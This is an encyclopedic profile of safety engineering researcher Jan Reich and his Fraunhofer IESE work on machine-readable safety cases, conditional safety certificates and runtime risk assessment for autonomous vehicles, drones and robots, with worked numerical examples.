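# Jan Reich, safety engineering researcher at Fraunhofer IESE

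## Education, posts, collaborators and funded projects

Jan Reich is a researcher in Kaiserslautern, Germany, who heads the Safety Engineering department of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE). The institute is part of the Fraunhofer Society, a large German organisation for applied research. Reich studies how to show that driverless vehicles, mobile robots and similar machines are safe enough to use. Much of his work moves part of that task into the machine, where onboard software checks some of the safety conditions during operation.

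Fraunhofer IESE's profile *Jan Reich* describes the department as working on methods for assurance, validation and safety monitoring, mainly for autonomous systems that work in complex surroundings and often contain machine learning. The department's everyday work is more conventional. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Functional Safety*, staff advise makers of cars, farm machinery and factory equipment on their industry's safety standards, write or review the safety documents, derive test cases, and license a modelling tool called safeTbox. IESE says it also researches self-monitoring machines because automation, networking and AI bring uncertainties that engineers can hardly address with the established techniques and standards.

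### Career

Reich received a master's degree in automotive computer science from TU Kaiserslautern (now part of the university RPTU) in 2017. That year he became a full-time researcher in the department he now runs. He may have worked with the institute earlier. IESE's publication list includes a 2015 workshop paper on iSaFe, a set of safety engineering tools, with a "J. Reich" among its four authors. The initial alone is weak evidence that this is him, but another of the four, Santiago Velasco, wrote with Jan Reich on a related subject in 2018.

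He then became an expert scientist at IESE, responsible for "Dynamic Assurances for Connected Autonomous Systems". He worked on safety evidence that either stays valid when the conditions around a networked machine change or is updated by software. He has led the department since 2024. His speaker profile for the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo, a trade fair in Stuttgart in June 2026, lists the same sequence of posts.

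Reich held a doctorate by 2 December 2026, when IESE called him "Dr. Jan Reich" in the press release *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), published through idw, a German news service that carries releases from research institutes. Five weeks earlier, in October, IESE had called him "Jan Reich" in another idw release, *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026). Press offices often drop academic titles, so the October release doesn't help to date the degree.

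By August 2024, the computer science bibliography dblp listed 24 conference and workshop papers and two journal articles under Jan Reich's name, the earliest from 2018. He is the first author of eight of them.

### Hazards, risk and the cost of pessimism

A hazard is a condition of a machine that can lead to harm, such as a driverless shuttle bus failing to brake for a person in its path in a pedestrian zone. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The same braking failure carries little risk at walking pace in an empty depot but a great deal at 30 km/h in a crowded street.

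Engineers turn the risk into an integrity level, a grade for how rigorously they must develop and check the function that guards against the hazard. For road vehicles they follow ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety. They rate each hazardous event for severity of injury (1 to 3), exposure, meaning how often the vehicle is in such a situation (1 to 4), and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that the people involved can hardly avert the harm). An event rated zero on any scale needs no integrity level. Otherwise, engineers can add the three ratings to find the level. A sum of ten gives level D, the strictest; nine gives C, eight B and seven A. Below seven, ordinary quality management is enough.

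For the shuttle at 30 km/h, the braking failure might rate 3 for severity, 4 for exposure because someone is nearly always close by, and 3 for controllability because there is no driver. Together, these ratings give level D. If the designers cap the speed at walking pace, severity may fall to 1 and the level to B. The cap would make the brakes much cheaper to develop but the shuttle much less useful.

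ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a driverless vehicle can also hurt someone while every part works as built, for example because its camera software fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

The results go into a safety case (also called an assurance case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has a top-level claim, such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe in this pedestrian zone at up to 15 km/h", and narrower claims about individual hazards, which test results and analyses support. IESE draws these arguments as diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language designed for them. If the operator moves the shuttle to another town or the maker changes its software, someone has to work out which parts of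 the argument still hold.

Traditionally, all of this happens at design time, when engineers develop a system and an authority approves it, rather than at runtime, when the system operates. Engineers cannot know at design time who will be standing beside the shuttle's route on a given afternoon, so they use a worst-case assumption, which is a fixed pessimistic value for a quantity that varies in operation.

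Some invented figures show what this costs. A person stands 2 metres from the shuttle's path. The shuttle reacts after 0.3 seconds and then loses 3 metres per second of speed every second. It has to be at a standstill before the person can get in its way. If the person moves at u metres per second, they need 2/u seconds to reach the path, so the shuttle's highest permissible speed in metres per second is

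v = 3 × (2/u − 0.3).

The result is 1.1 metres per second (about 4 km/h) for a running child (u = 3) and 5.1 metres per second (about 18 km/h) for a strolling adult (u = 1). A designer who must set one value for everybody has to use the child's, so the shuttle passes every bench and shop window at about walking pace.

RPTU's robotics laboratory, the RRLab, describes the same problem in *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, a project with IESE. The lab attributes "unacceptable availability" (the machine is too rarely able to do its job) largely to overly conservative assumptions about how nearby people and machines will behave. The partners set out to test an alternative, dynamic risk assessment, in simulation and on a real autonomous shuttle bus. With this method, the system estimates during operation how dangerous the present situation is. In the example,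 it would allow 18 km/h past the strolling adult and slow down for the child.

With this method, if the software mistakes the running child for a strolling adult, the shuttle is still travelling at about 14 km/h when the child reaches its path. This cannot happen with the worst-case value, because the speed then doesn't depend on telling the two apart. When the speed does depend on the software's estimate, the engineers have to show in the safety case that the estimate is good enough, and much of Reich's research is about how they could do this.

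### Collaborators

Reich joined an existing programme. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, both then at IESE, had published on conditional safety certification in 2013, and Schneider wrote his 2014 dissertation on it. He proposed that engineers approve a set of guarantees in advance, each valid only if stated conditions hold at runtime. IESE calls the result a conditional safety certificate, or ConSert. Schneider is Reich's most frequent co-author among the senior researchers, having co-written eight of the 24 conference and workshop papers in the dblp list.

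Trapp made the wider argument for moving safety checks into operation in his 2016 habilitation (the second, larger thesis by which German academics qualify for a professorship), *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*. He started from a weakness of design-time approval other than the shuttle's slowness. Established methods assume that engineers have completely specified and configured a system before they assess it, but cars that link up on the road, or medical devices that a hospital connects as it needs them, form combinations that no one specified. Trapp proposed breaking conventional safety analyses into modules, expressing them as formal models, and letting the systems evaluate these models themselves when they connect.

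Trapp later moved to the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich. While working there, he co-wrote a 2020 paper with Reich on SINADRA, a framework in which a vehicle uses probabilistic inference to estimate the risk of its current traffic situation. They aimed it particularly at situations short of the worst case, where a fixed worst-case assumption wastes the most performance.

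Schneider and Trapp introduced the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) in 2015 with Yiannis Papadopoulos of the University of Hull and several industrial researchers. A DDI is a machine-readable record that links a system's safety claims to the models and analyses behind them. Reich was the lead author, with Schneider and others, of a main paper on using DDIs at runtime, *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (2020). The paper brought together IESE, Hull, the University of York and the Austrian engineering company AVL. Papadopoulos is known for automating the construction of fault trees, the diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. Tim Kelly of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation, which is used to set out safety arguments. Both kinds of expertise are relevant to a DDI because it has to hold the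 failure analysis and the safety argument in one record.

Rasmus Adler, also at IESE, had worked on vehicle architectures that keep functioning after a fault. He and Reich have written mainly on machine learning and on dynamic risk management, the IESE scheme that assesses risk and the system's own capabilities at runtime and controls the system's behaviour. They wrote an overview of the scheme with Schneider and Peter Liggesmeyer, the institute's director for many years. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) presents safety assurance as a particularly important obstacle to cooperative and automated cyber-physical systems, meaning software that senses and acts on the physical world, often together with other such systems. All four authors list IESE as their affiliation, and the paper is the closest thing to a joint statement of the institute's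 position.

Reich has contributed to machine learning research led by others. In 2021 and 2022 he co-wrote four papers with Adler, Michael Kläs and Lisa Jöckel, two of them also with Janek Groß. Kläs is the first author of three and Groß of the fourth. The papers discuss how a vehicle should handle the uncertainty of components that learn their behaviour from data, such as software that recognises pedestrians in camera images, and what evidence about these components belongs in a safety case.

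### Projects

Public research programmes and industrial partners have paid for much of this work. The table lists the main projects and what Reich did in each.

| Project | Years | Funder and partners | Reich's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEIS (Dependability Engineering Innovation for Cyber-Physical Systems) | January 2017 to December 2019 | European Union, grant 732242; co-authors from AVL and the universities of Hull and York | Lead author or co-author of papers on DDIs |
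| VVM (PEGASUS Verification and Validation Methods) | July 2019 to June 2023 | German economics ministry; part of a lead initiative of the carmakers' association VDA; partners included Bosch, ZF and TU Braunschweig | Coordinated the safety argumentation framework |
| Research collaboration with Hitachi | Related papers 2022 to 2023 | Hitachi | Probable, as co-author of those papers |
| AI4SDV (AI-assisted methods and tools for Software-Defined Vehicle engineering automation) | September 2026 to October 2029 | Chips Joint Undertaking (EU); more than 50 partners, among them Infineon, Valeo and Mercedes-Benz Tech Innovation | Head of the IESE department that contributes the safety engineering |
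| Mod2SDV (Safe and Secure Modular Architectures for the Next-Generation Vehicle) | Began shortly before December 2026 | Partners from industry and research | Head of the IESE department that contributes the safety engineering |

DEIS began the year Reich joined Fraunhofer IESE, and it determined the subject of his early papers. The institute says its main contributions to the project were the DDI concept and the tools for building DDIs.

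Reich had his clearest personal responsibility in the VVM project, where he coordinated the framework for the safety argument. The project's partners wanted a method for building safety cases for vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over, so that authorities could approve the vehicles for city traffic. Reich had to get research groups and competing companies to fit their evidence into one structure.

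His link to the Hitachi collaboration is less certain. IESE describes the collaboration as a study of the scope that future safety engineering for autonomous driving will need, but names no staff. Institute researchers published on automated driving with Satoshi Otsuka and Tasuku Ishigooka in 2018 and 2019. Reich wrote with both in 2022, on mobile robots that share a workspace with people, and published two more papers with Otsuka in 2023. If Otsuka and Ishigooka are the Hitachi authors, as seems likely, Reich's share of the work concerned robots and the extension of autonomous systems to new operating conditions more than the autonomous driving project that IESE describes.

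The two newest projects concern the software-defined vehicle, whose functions are largely set by software and change with updates after sale. *AI4SDV*, a project page by the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS), lists 55 participating organisations, including the VDA and four companies of the AVL group, with which Reich had worked on DDIs. The project aims to use AI to speed up the engineering of vehicle software, and IESE works on keeping the safety evidence up to date with the software.

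Mod2SDV is a project to determine which safety evidence remains valid after a software update. IESE is scientific co-lead of one work package, called "Process and Safety Verification" in the English release. The German version, idw's *Fraunhofer IESE beschleunigt sichere Softwareupdates für Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), uses "Sicherheitsnachweis", which means the whole body of proof that a system is safe. That is closer to "safety case" than to "verification", and it places the work package in Reich's field. He has spoken publicly about both projects as head of the department. That role makes him responsible for the institute's safety work in them, but it does not show how much of the research he does himself.

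## Machine-readable safety records and conditional certificates

Reich's early papers start from a practical weakness of safety cases. The argument is usually in one document, while the hazard lists, fault trees, design models and test reports that support it are in others. If engineers give the shuttle bus a new brake controller and redraw the fault tree for its brakes, the safety case still contains the old claim about how rarely the brakes fail and still cites the fault tree as evidence. Someone has to read both documents to check whether the new tree supports the old claim.

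In their 2020 paper on runtime monitors, Reich and colleagues called this missing formal link between arguments and evidence a fundamental problem of current practice. *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (2021) identifies the same problem for development teams that release software continually.

A Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) combines the argument and the evidence in one connected model. It contains claims about what a system guarantees to other systems, the analyses that support those claims, and the demands other systems must meet for the claims to hold. Unlike an ordinary safety case, it also includes the models behind the evidence, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains. A person or a program can therefore trace an assumption back to its source, such as a fault tree. Engineers create the DDI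 during design and maintain it for the product's lifetime.

Programs can read DDIs from different companies only if they share the same structure. The partners in DEIS, the EU project behind the concept, therefore defined the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel. It specifies which elements a DDI may contain, such as hazards, functions, failure causes and protective measures, and how they may connect, but not how engineers arrive at the content. *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities*, a DEIS white paper that Reich co-wrote, describes converters that turn the output of existing safety tools into DDIs. A supplier can also hide the details of its design and share only what the customer needs for a sound integration.

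### Automated checks of the evidence

In *Automated Evidence Analysis of Safety Arguments Using Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Zeller and Schneider (2019) used the links in a DDI to check evidence automatically. They applied this to the European Train Control System, whose onboard and trackside parts often come from different companies. Their scripts check safety requirements against fault trees for the components and against records of the safety process, which a safety engineer otherwise does by hand.

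According to the DEIS white paper, the specification for the same train control system allows the safety-critical trackside functions at most 0.67 failures per billion hours, or about one in 170,000 years. To show that the equipment meets this target, experts currently work through a series of questions by hand and write the answers into the safety case. In the DEIS method, a program fills in templates for the argument, using models of the equipment and a formal description of the steps that the railway safety standard requires.

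The white paper also describes how a manufacturer could use DDIs to compare suppliers' parts. In its example, the target is 2 failures per billion hours at 40 °C, so a part with 3 failures per billion hours at 30 °C is clearly unsuitable. A DDI keeps each failure rate together with the temperature at which it applies, without which the rate means little.

Reich, Zeller and Schneider argued that their method saves effort and removes a source of human error. Their case study illustrates how the checks work on an industrial system, but a comparison with engineers doing the same job by hand would be stronger evidence. A script can repeat a check the same way each time, but it cannot detect a failure that the engineer left out of the fault tree.

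Retouniotis, Papadopoulos and Sorokos (2025), in *Andromeda*, acknowledge that their own similar tool has the same limit, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". But they say reviewers can scrutinise an argument much more easily when software links it to the system models than when it is on paper.

In *Argument-Driven Safety Engineering of a Generic Infusion Pump with Digital Dependability Identities* (2020), Reich, Frey and colleagues applied DDIs to a generic infusion pump, a machine that delivers fluids such as medicines into a patient's body. Using the pump's public safety documents, they connected the safety argument to the hazard assessment, safety analysis, architecture, requirements and validation, so that software could help with flaws that appear when the product changes. They found that DDIs can capture the safety aspects that matter for the pump. Because the documents came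 from outside the project, this was a fairer test of the format than an example built to fit it. The finding does not show whether engineers who use DDIs build safer pumps.

DDIs do not seem to have changed everyday practice much. Papadopoulos and Sorokos co-wrote the 2020 paper on runtime monitors, yet in *Andromeda* they still describe safety cases as often ad hoc and disconnected from system models. Other groups are developing their own tools for the problem. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues present software that regenerates the safety argument whenever a formal specification or its verification result changes. They too criticise the usual separation between assurance during development and at runtime.

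### Conditional certificates

The DDI as described so far is a tool for engineers at their desks, which is not enough when machines are connected for the first time in the field. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021), the openly posted version of the 2015 paper that introduced DDIs, gives an example from farming. Some implements can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls them. Tractors, implements, control terminals and GPS receivers come from many manufacturers, and nobody can analyse every combination in advance.

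Their answer was Schneider's conditional safety certificate, the ConSert. It has three kinds of element:

- A guarantee is a safety property that the system offers to others.
- A demand is a safety property that it needs from another system.
- Runtime evidence is the yes-or-no result of a check during operation, for example whether the surrounding temperature is within limits.

A guarantee holds if the demands and the runtime evidence listed for it hold. A certificate usually contains several guarantees of different quality, and the system uses the best one whose conditions are met at that moment.

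People still make most of the judgements. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument by hand before they issue a ConSert, as they would for a conventional certificate. At runtime, the machines only match demands with guarantees and evaluate the conditions. In 2015, Schneider and colleagues called ConSerts an "embryonic" form of the DDI, because they covered only safety and were not yet mature.

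ConSerts rely on sound engineering at design time, but little research had examined how to derive them from it before the 2020 paper by Reich and colleagues. In their method, engineers first build a design-time DDI, which is the full safety case with its hazard assessment, fault trees and design models. They then reduce it to a runtime DDI for each machine, which contains the guarantees and demands, the logic between them, and a list of what the machine has to monitor. The justification for that logic is kept only in the design-time DDI.

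### The two-truck platoon

Reich and colleagues demonstrated the method on two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the lead truck, and software controls the speed of the one behind. The hazard is that the distance between the trucks falls below the safe distance. The researchers rated this hazard at level D, the strictest level in ISO 26262.

For the safe distance, they used a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017. In slightly simplified notation, it is

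d = v<sub>F</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>F</sub> + aρ)² / 2b<sub>F</sub> − v<sub>L</sub>² / 2b<sub>L</sub>.

Here v<sub>F</sub> and v<sub>L</sub> are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The follower's weakest braking is b<sub>F</sub>, and the leader's strongest braking is b<sub>L</sub>.

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it reacts, if it is accelerating at the worst possible moment. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the leader's braking distance, because the leader also moves forward while it stops. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

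In an invented example, both trucks travel at 22 m/s (79 km/h), the follower can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and the leader can brake at 9.81 m/s². With a reaction time of 1.0 second, the safe distance is 22 + 0.5 + 52.9 − 24.7, or about 50.7 metres. Shortening the reaction time to 0.5 seconds reduces the distance to about 37.1 metres.

For each quantity in the formula, the engineers can either assume the worst case or monitor the real value. A worst-case assumption is simple, but they have to justify it, and the trucks drive further apart than they usually need to. A monitor allows shorter distances but has to meet the same integrity level as the hazard, in this case D, which can require measuring the quantity in a second, independent way.

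Reich and colleagues chose to monitor the two speeds and to assume worst-case values for acceleration and braking. They split the reaction time into the follower's computing time, for which they kept a worst-case value, and the radio link's delay, which the follower monitors.

With the invented values, the safe distance would shrink most if the follower no longer had to assume the worst case for the leader's braking. If the follower knew that the leader could brake at no more than 6 m/s², the safe distance at a reaction time of 0.5 seconds would fall from 37.1 to 21.4 metres. *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (2024) describes this option, in which the leader reports its braking capability so that the follower does not have to assume the best possible brakes.

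The distance belongs to the pair of trucks and not to either of them, so the engineers also had to divide up the duties. They gave the follower overall responsibility for safety, because it is the only truck that can bring the platoon into a safe state if the link fails. They did not want to rely on the leader's driver for this. The leader supplies its own speed, which its internal sensors measure much better than the follower could from behind. The resulting certificates look like this:

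| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | Safe platooning at a short distance | Link delay under 300 ms; own speed measurement healthy; leader's reported speed at most 2 km/h too high |
| Follower | Safe platooning at a medium distance | Link delay under 300 ms; own speed measurement healthy; leader's reported speed at most 4 km/h too high |
| Follower | No safe platooning | None |
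| Leader | Reported speed at most 2 km/h too high | Wheel-speed measurement and engine-based speed calculation both healthy |
| Leader | Reported speed at most 4 km/h too high | Engine-based speed calculation healthy |
| Leader | No safe speed report | None |

The limits concern overstatements of the leader's speed, which make the leader's braking distance seem longer and the safe distance seem shorter than they are.

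If the wheel-speed measurement fails, the leader can still calculate its speed from the engine, but it then guarantees only the 4 km/h error limit. This doesn't meet the requirement for the follower's best guarantee, so the follower switches to its second guarantee and increases the distance. With the invented values and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the safe distance increases from 38.3 to 39.5 metres, and the trucks can continue as a platoon. If the engine-based calculation also fails, platooning ends.

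### Variants and assumptions

The certificates cover only the variants that engineers prepared beforehand. If the follower needs 0.2 seconds for its computations and the link delay rises to 0.8 seconds, the reaction time is 1.0 second, and according to the formula the trucks could safely continue 50.7 metres apart. But both of the follower's platooning guarantees require a delay under 300 ms, so the platoon has to break up. The engineers could add a third guarantee for slow links, but that would take more design and certification work.

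This kind of gap reduces performance but not safety. A wrong assumption is more dangerous. If the follower is overloaded and can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 49.7 metres at a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, but it would still keep about 37. Every condition in the certificates could hold, because none of them concerns the follower's brakes. Reich and colleagues deal with this at design time. They state in their safety argument that the worst-case values must be valid for the conditions in which the trucks operate, and engineers have to support this with evidence. A reviewer can therefore challenge the assumption, but the truck itself still cannot detect that it is false.

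Adding more monitors will not always help. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that not every property engineers have verified can be monitored directly at runtime. The follower's full braking power probably cannot be, since a truck seldom brakes hard enough to show it.

The platoon demonstrates an engineering method and is not a field trial. Reich and colleagues derived the models and certificates for an industrial use case but report no test drives, distances or fuel savings. They conclude only that the demonstration "suggests" DDIs can connect established safety practice with assurance at runtime.

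### Agreement between manufacturers

A follower from one manufacturer can use a speed guarantee from another only if both agree on the service, the possible errors, the units and the required confidence. The 2015 paper already named the lack of a common model as an obstacle. It called it unrealistic to make every company in a supply chain use the same method and instead proposed a shared exchange format, which became the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel. Reich and colleagues added a rule of thumb from earlier projects, which was to divide the duties so that the machines exchange as few services and demands as possible.

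Even with a common format, manufacturers still have to agree on the content. In their 2024 overview of dynamic risk management, the wider scheme that includes ConSerts, Schneider and colleagues require every participating system to supply standardised models for use at runtime. They see no fundamental barrier to creating these conditions but concede that it is often unclear who should take the lead. They also observe that manufacturers still design cars as mostly closed systems and use connectivity mainly for entertainment and convenience. This limits demand for certificates whose main benefit comes from cooperation between brands.

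There are some signs of uptake. According to the same overview, standardisation work has begun to refer to DDIs. Fraunhofer IESE offers ConSerts to industry for use at runtime and, during development, for assembling safety cases for products with many variants. The institute has also started an open handbook for practitioners. According to its introduction, *Overture*, the approach had until then been accessible mainly through scientific papers.

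The handbook's *A Worked Example* describes a robot that picks parts out of bins while a person brings and collects boxes at the same workbench. Factories may be an easier place to start than public roads. A factory's layout changes often enough to make repeated safety assessments expensive, and a single operator can decide which machines to buy.

*CoSafe* (2026) presents a newer approach that requires less of manufacturers because it works without changes to the vehicles' driving software. Its safety layer assesses a whole traffic scene, identifies unsafe automated vehicles and, where necessary, overrides them with coordinated safe paths. In tests with seven driving systems on the InterDrive benchmark, it reduced safety violations by 87.8% on average and raised the driving score by 70%. The platoon paper has no comparable measurements. However, a benchmark measures how often an intervention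 helps in the tested scenes, whereas a ConSert is meant to give an assessor a reason, before the vehicles meet, to accept that they can cooperate safely.

### SafeDrones

The conditions in a ConSert are either true or false, but wear and overheating are matters of degree. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022), which Reich co-wrote with eleven others, presents a prototype that estimates a drone's probability of failure during flight. The prototype is based on what the paper calls an executable DDI: the drone carries safety models from the design stage and feeds them live sensor data.

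The prototype starts from a fault tree in which the drone can fail through its battery, its propulsion or its processor. Each branch has its own model, and a sensor reading updates it. For the battery and the propulsion, the authors used Markov models, which describe a component as moving between states, such as four levels of charge, with a certain probability. For the processor, they used the Arrhenius equation, which relates expected life to temperature:

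M = M₀ / exp[(E/k)(1/T₀ − 1/T)].

M is the mean time to failure at the actual temperature T, and M₀ is the mean time to failure at a reference temperature T₀, with both temperatures in kelvin. E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly heat shortens the processor's life, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The paper assumes a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours at 29 °C and an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts. With these values, the equation gives about 190 hours at 80 °C, a temperature chosen here for illustration.

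They tested the prototype with a commercial four-rotor drone that looked for power-line poles from a height of about 50 metres. The software read the battery level and processor temperature every second and was to call for an emergency landing if the estimated probability of failure exceeded 0.9. In a normal 750-second mission, the estimate stayed below this threshold. In a second scenario, they simulated a drop in battery level from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds and a processor that began to overheat after 400 seconds. The estimate crossed the threshold after 500 seconds, which would have ended the mission early.

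The test shows that the calculation can run during a mission and responds to faults, but not that the probabilities are right, which would require data on how often real drones fail in such conditions. The threshold is also hard to accept as a safety limit, since a drone with an estimated 89% chance of failure could keep flying. Aslansefat and colleagues say that safety experts should set the threshold, which depends on the mission and the time needed to land.

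The study covered a single drone, although the authors intend executable DDIs for groups of robots that can take over each other's tasks. SafeDrones has since become a documented software package that also handles drones with eight rotors. The authors assumed perfect monitoring in the 2022 study and left false alarms, missed faults and measurement uncertainty to future work. If a temperature sensor reads too low, the software will overestimate the processor's remaining life and may let the drone fly on when it should land.

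## Assessing risk while the machine is running

The certificates and failure models described so far mostly concern the condition of the machines. Dynamic risk assessment also takes their surroundings into account, because a weak battery is a serious danger for a drone above a crowd but a minor one above an empty field. Software estimates how likely the present situation is to lead to harm and how severe the harm would be. The design-time ratings in ISO 26262 also cover likelihood and severity, but for whole classes of situations.

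### What physical measures leave out

Software can also judge danger from motion alone. The usual measure is time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. If two cars drive 10 metres apart at the same speed, their time to collision is infinite, even when a pedestrian is about to step out in front of the front car. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of rules behind the platoon's safe distance, goes to the other extreme by assuming that the front vehicle may brake as hard as possible at any moment.

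Schneider and colleagues argue in their 2024 overview that such measures cannot match human judgement because they don't account for how road users respond to one another. They also point out that human drivers break the RSS rules quite often, so a car that obeys the rules may be too cautious without being any safer.

The same rules can also be too lax. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes a car following another at the RSS distance on a motorway. The car in front swerves at the last moment around a broken-down truck, leaving the truck directly ahead of the follower. With the platoon's invented values (22 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a distance of 37.1 metres), the follower needs about 59 metres to stop. If the front car swerves 10 metres before the truck, the follower has little more than 50. The RSS distance was safe with respect to the car in front but did not allow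 for the truck.

Others at Fraunhofer worked on runtime risk assessment before Reich. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) proposed that systems assess their own safety and optimise their performance at runtime. In his Kaiserslautern dissertation, *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, Feth (2020) developed a method for rating the risk of a vehicle's behaviour during operation. He wanted measures that would work in any situation, so he left out road layout, weather, traffic rules and the interaction between road users, all of which Reich's framework includes.

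### SINADRA

In *SINADRA*, Reich and Trapp (2020) objected that existing methods of dynamic risk assessment did not use knowledge about the surroundings, as people do, and that engineers had no systematic way to assure these methods at design time. SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) therefore includes a process for building and assuring a risk monitor for a particular operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work. The monitor is built around a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with conditional probabilities, which software uses to infer variables it cannot observe from those it can.

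A year later, Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the concept into an open-source program. It works in four steps:

1. It detects the class of situation, for example following a car towards a pedestrian crossing.
2. It uses a Bayesian network to infer what another road user intends to do.
3. It generates a distribution of paths that the road user might take.
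4. It calculates the risk from these paths.

The second step uses causes that point to a change in behaviour before it happens. SINADRA can take into account that the driver in front has a reason to brake, while a purely physical method detects the braking only once the car slows down.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Two cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 10 metres apart, and a person stands at the kerb ahead of the first. Suppose that one in ten people who stand there intends to cross. Of those, 90% face the road, and so do 30% of the others. The software in the second car sees that the person is facing the road, so the probability that they intend to cross is

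0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

If the front driver brakes for 80% of people who intend to cross and for 2% of those who do not, the probability of braking is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 21.5%. For a person facing away from the road, the same calculation gives 3.2%.

The next step is to consider the possible paths. Suppose that, of the drivers who brake, 70% brake gently, at 3 m/s², and 30% brake hard, at 8 m/s². The second car reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It avoids the first car if that car brakes gently, but hits it at about 18 km/h if it brakes hard. The risk is therefore a 6.5% chance of a collision at that speed if the person faces the road, and a 1% chance if they face away. The time to collision is infinite in both cases.

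A chance of 1% is still far too high for a real road, so this car would have to drop back either way. At 12.2 metres it could stop in time even if the car ahead braked hard, and a fixed worst-case rule would require that distance everywhere. A risk monitor is useful only if it can show that in many situations hard braking is unlikely enough for a shorter distance to be acceptable.

Reich, Wellstein and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to apply their program to the same kind of problem, the risk that the vehicle in front brakes. They present this as an example of how to use the component, and it shows that the four steps work together as software. Only data from real traffic could show whether the estimates match how real drivers behave.

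### Dynamic risk management

A risk estimate makes a vehicle safer only when something acts on it. In what Schneider and colleagues call dynamic risk management, the system runs a continuous loop in which it monitors itself and its surroundings, assesses the risk, assesses its own capabilities, plans a response and carries it out. The loop is adapted from research on self-managing computer systems.

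For the shuttle bus, the loop might go as follows. Its sensors, perhaps with help from a camera at the crossing, detect two people on the pavement and a dirty lens on the shuttle. The risk assessment estimates how likely the people are to step into the road. It treats the shuttle as a black box, working out what would happen if the shuttle failed to brake without considering why it might fail. The capability assessment, for which IESE uses ConSerts, determines what the shuttle can still guarantee with the dirty lens. The planning step then sets a speed limit that fits both results and passes it to the driving software.

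Because the loop combines the two assessments, the shuttle can tolerate a fault in situations where the fault does little harm. With a weakened brake, it might continue along an empty street to the depot, whereas a conventional design would stop it on the spot. The shuttle can also lower the risk, for example by slowing down so that a collision would be less severe.

In this scheme, the driving software keeps its own safety rules, and dynamic risk management adjusts values in them that engineers would otherwise fix at design time. If the software uses RSS, dynamic risk management could change how hard the car in front is assumed to brake. Fraunhofer IESE's white paper on machines such as construction vehicles, *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, calls this method "assurable parameter management", meaning that engineers have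 to prove that the changes are safe.

Schneider and colleagues expect the two assessments to differ in how far engineers can trust them. ConSerts consist of simple yes-or-no logic, so engineers can develop them to a high integrity level with ordinary methods. Risk assessment may need AI-based models, and it is an open question whether safety measures for such models can be as effective as those for conventional software. Schneider and colleagues therefore allow a risk assessment without a safety-grade integrity level, with simpler layers behind it. The last layer is conventional and is responsible for safety, but ideally the other layers work so well that it rarely has to act.

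Uncertain perception affects both assessments. If fog makes the camera unreliable, the shuttle's capabilities are lower and its risk estimate should be higher. Schneider and colleagues warn that engineers must carefully separate the two assessments where they overlap. Otherwise, the shuttle might slow down twice for the same fog.

### Robots, a shuttle and a driving controller

Warehouses were a simpler place to try the scheme than roads. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) covers mobile robots that share a workspace with people. Co-authors Satoshi Otsuka and Tasuku Ishigooka work in Hitachi's research group. Existing safety concepts either keep robots and people apart or stop a robot whenever its planned path crosses a danger zone around a worker. The zone is large because it covers every direction in which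 the worker might suddenly move.

The researchers first analysed how risks and capabilities vary in a logistics application and built models of both. Software on the robot then uses these models, through SINADRA and ConSerts, to decide how much caution a situation requires. According to Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), the risk estimate can draw on, for example, a worker's current task or how people have previously moved at the same spot.

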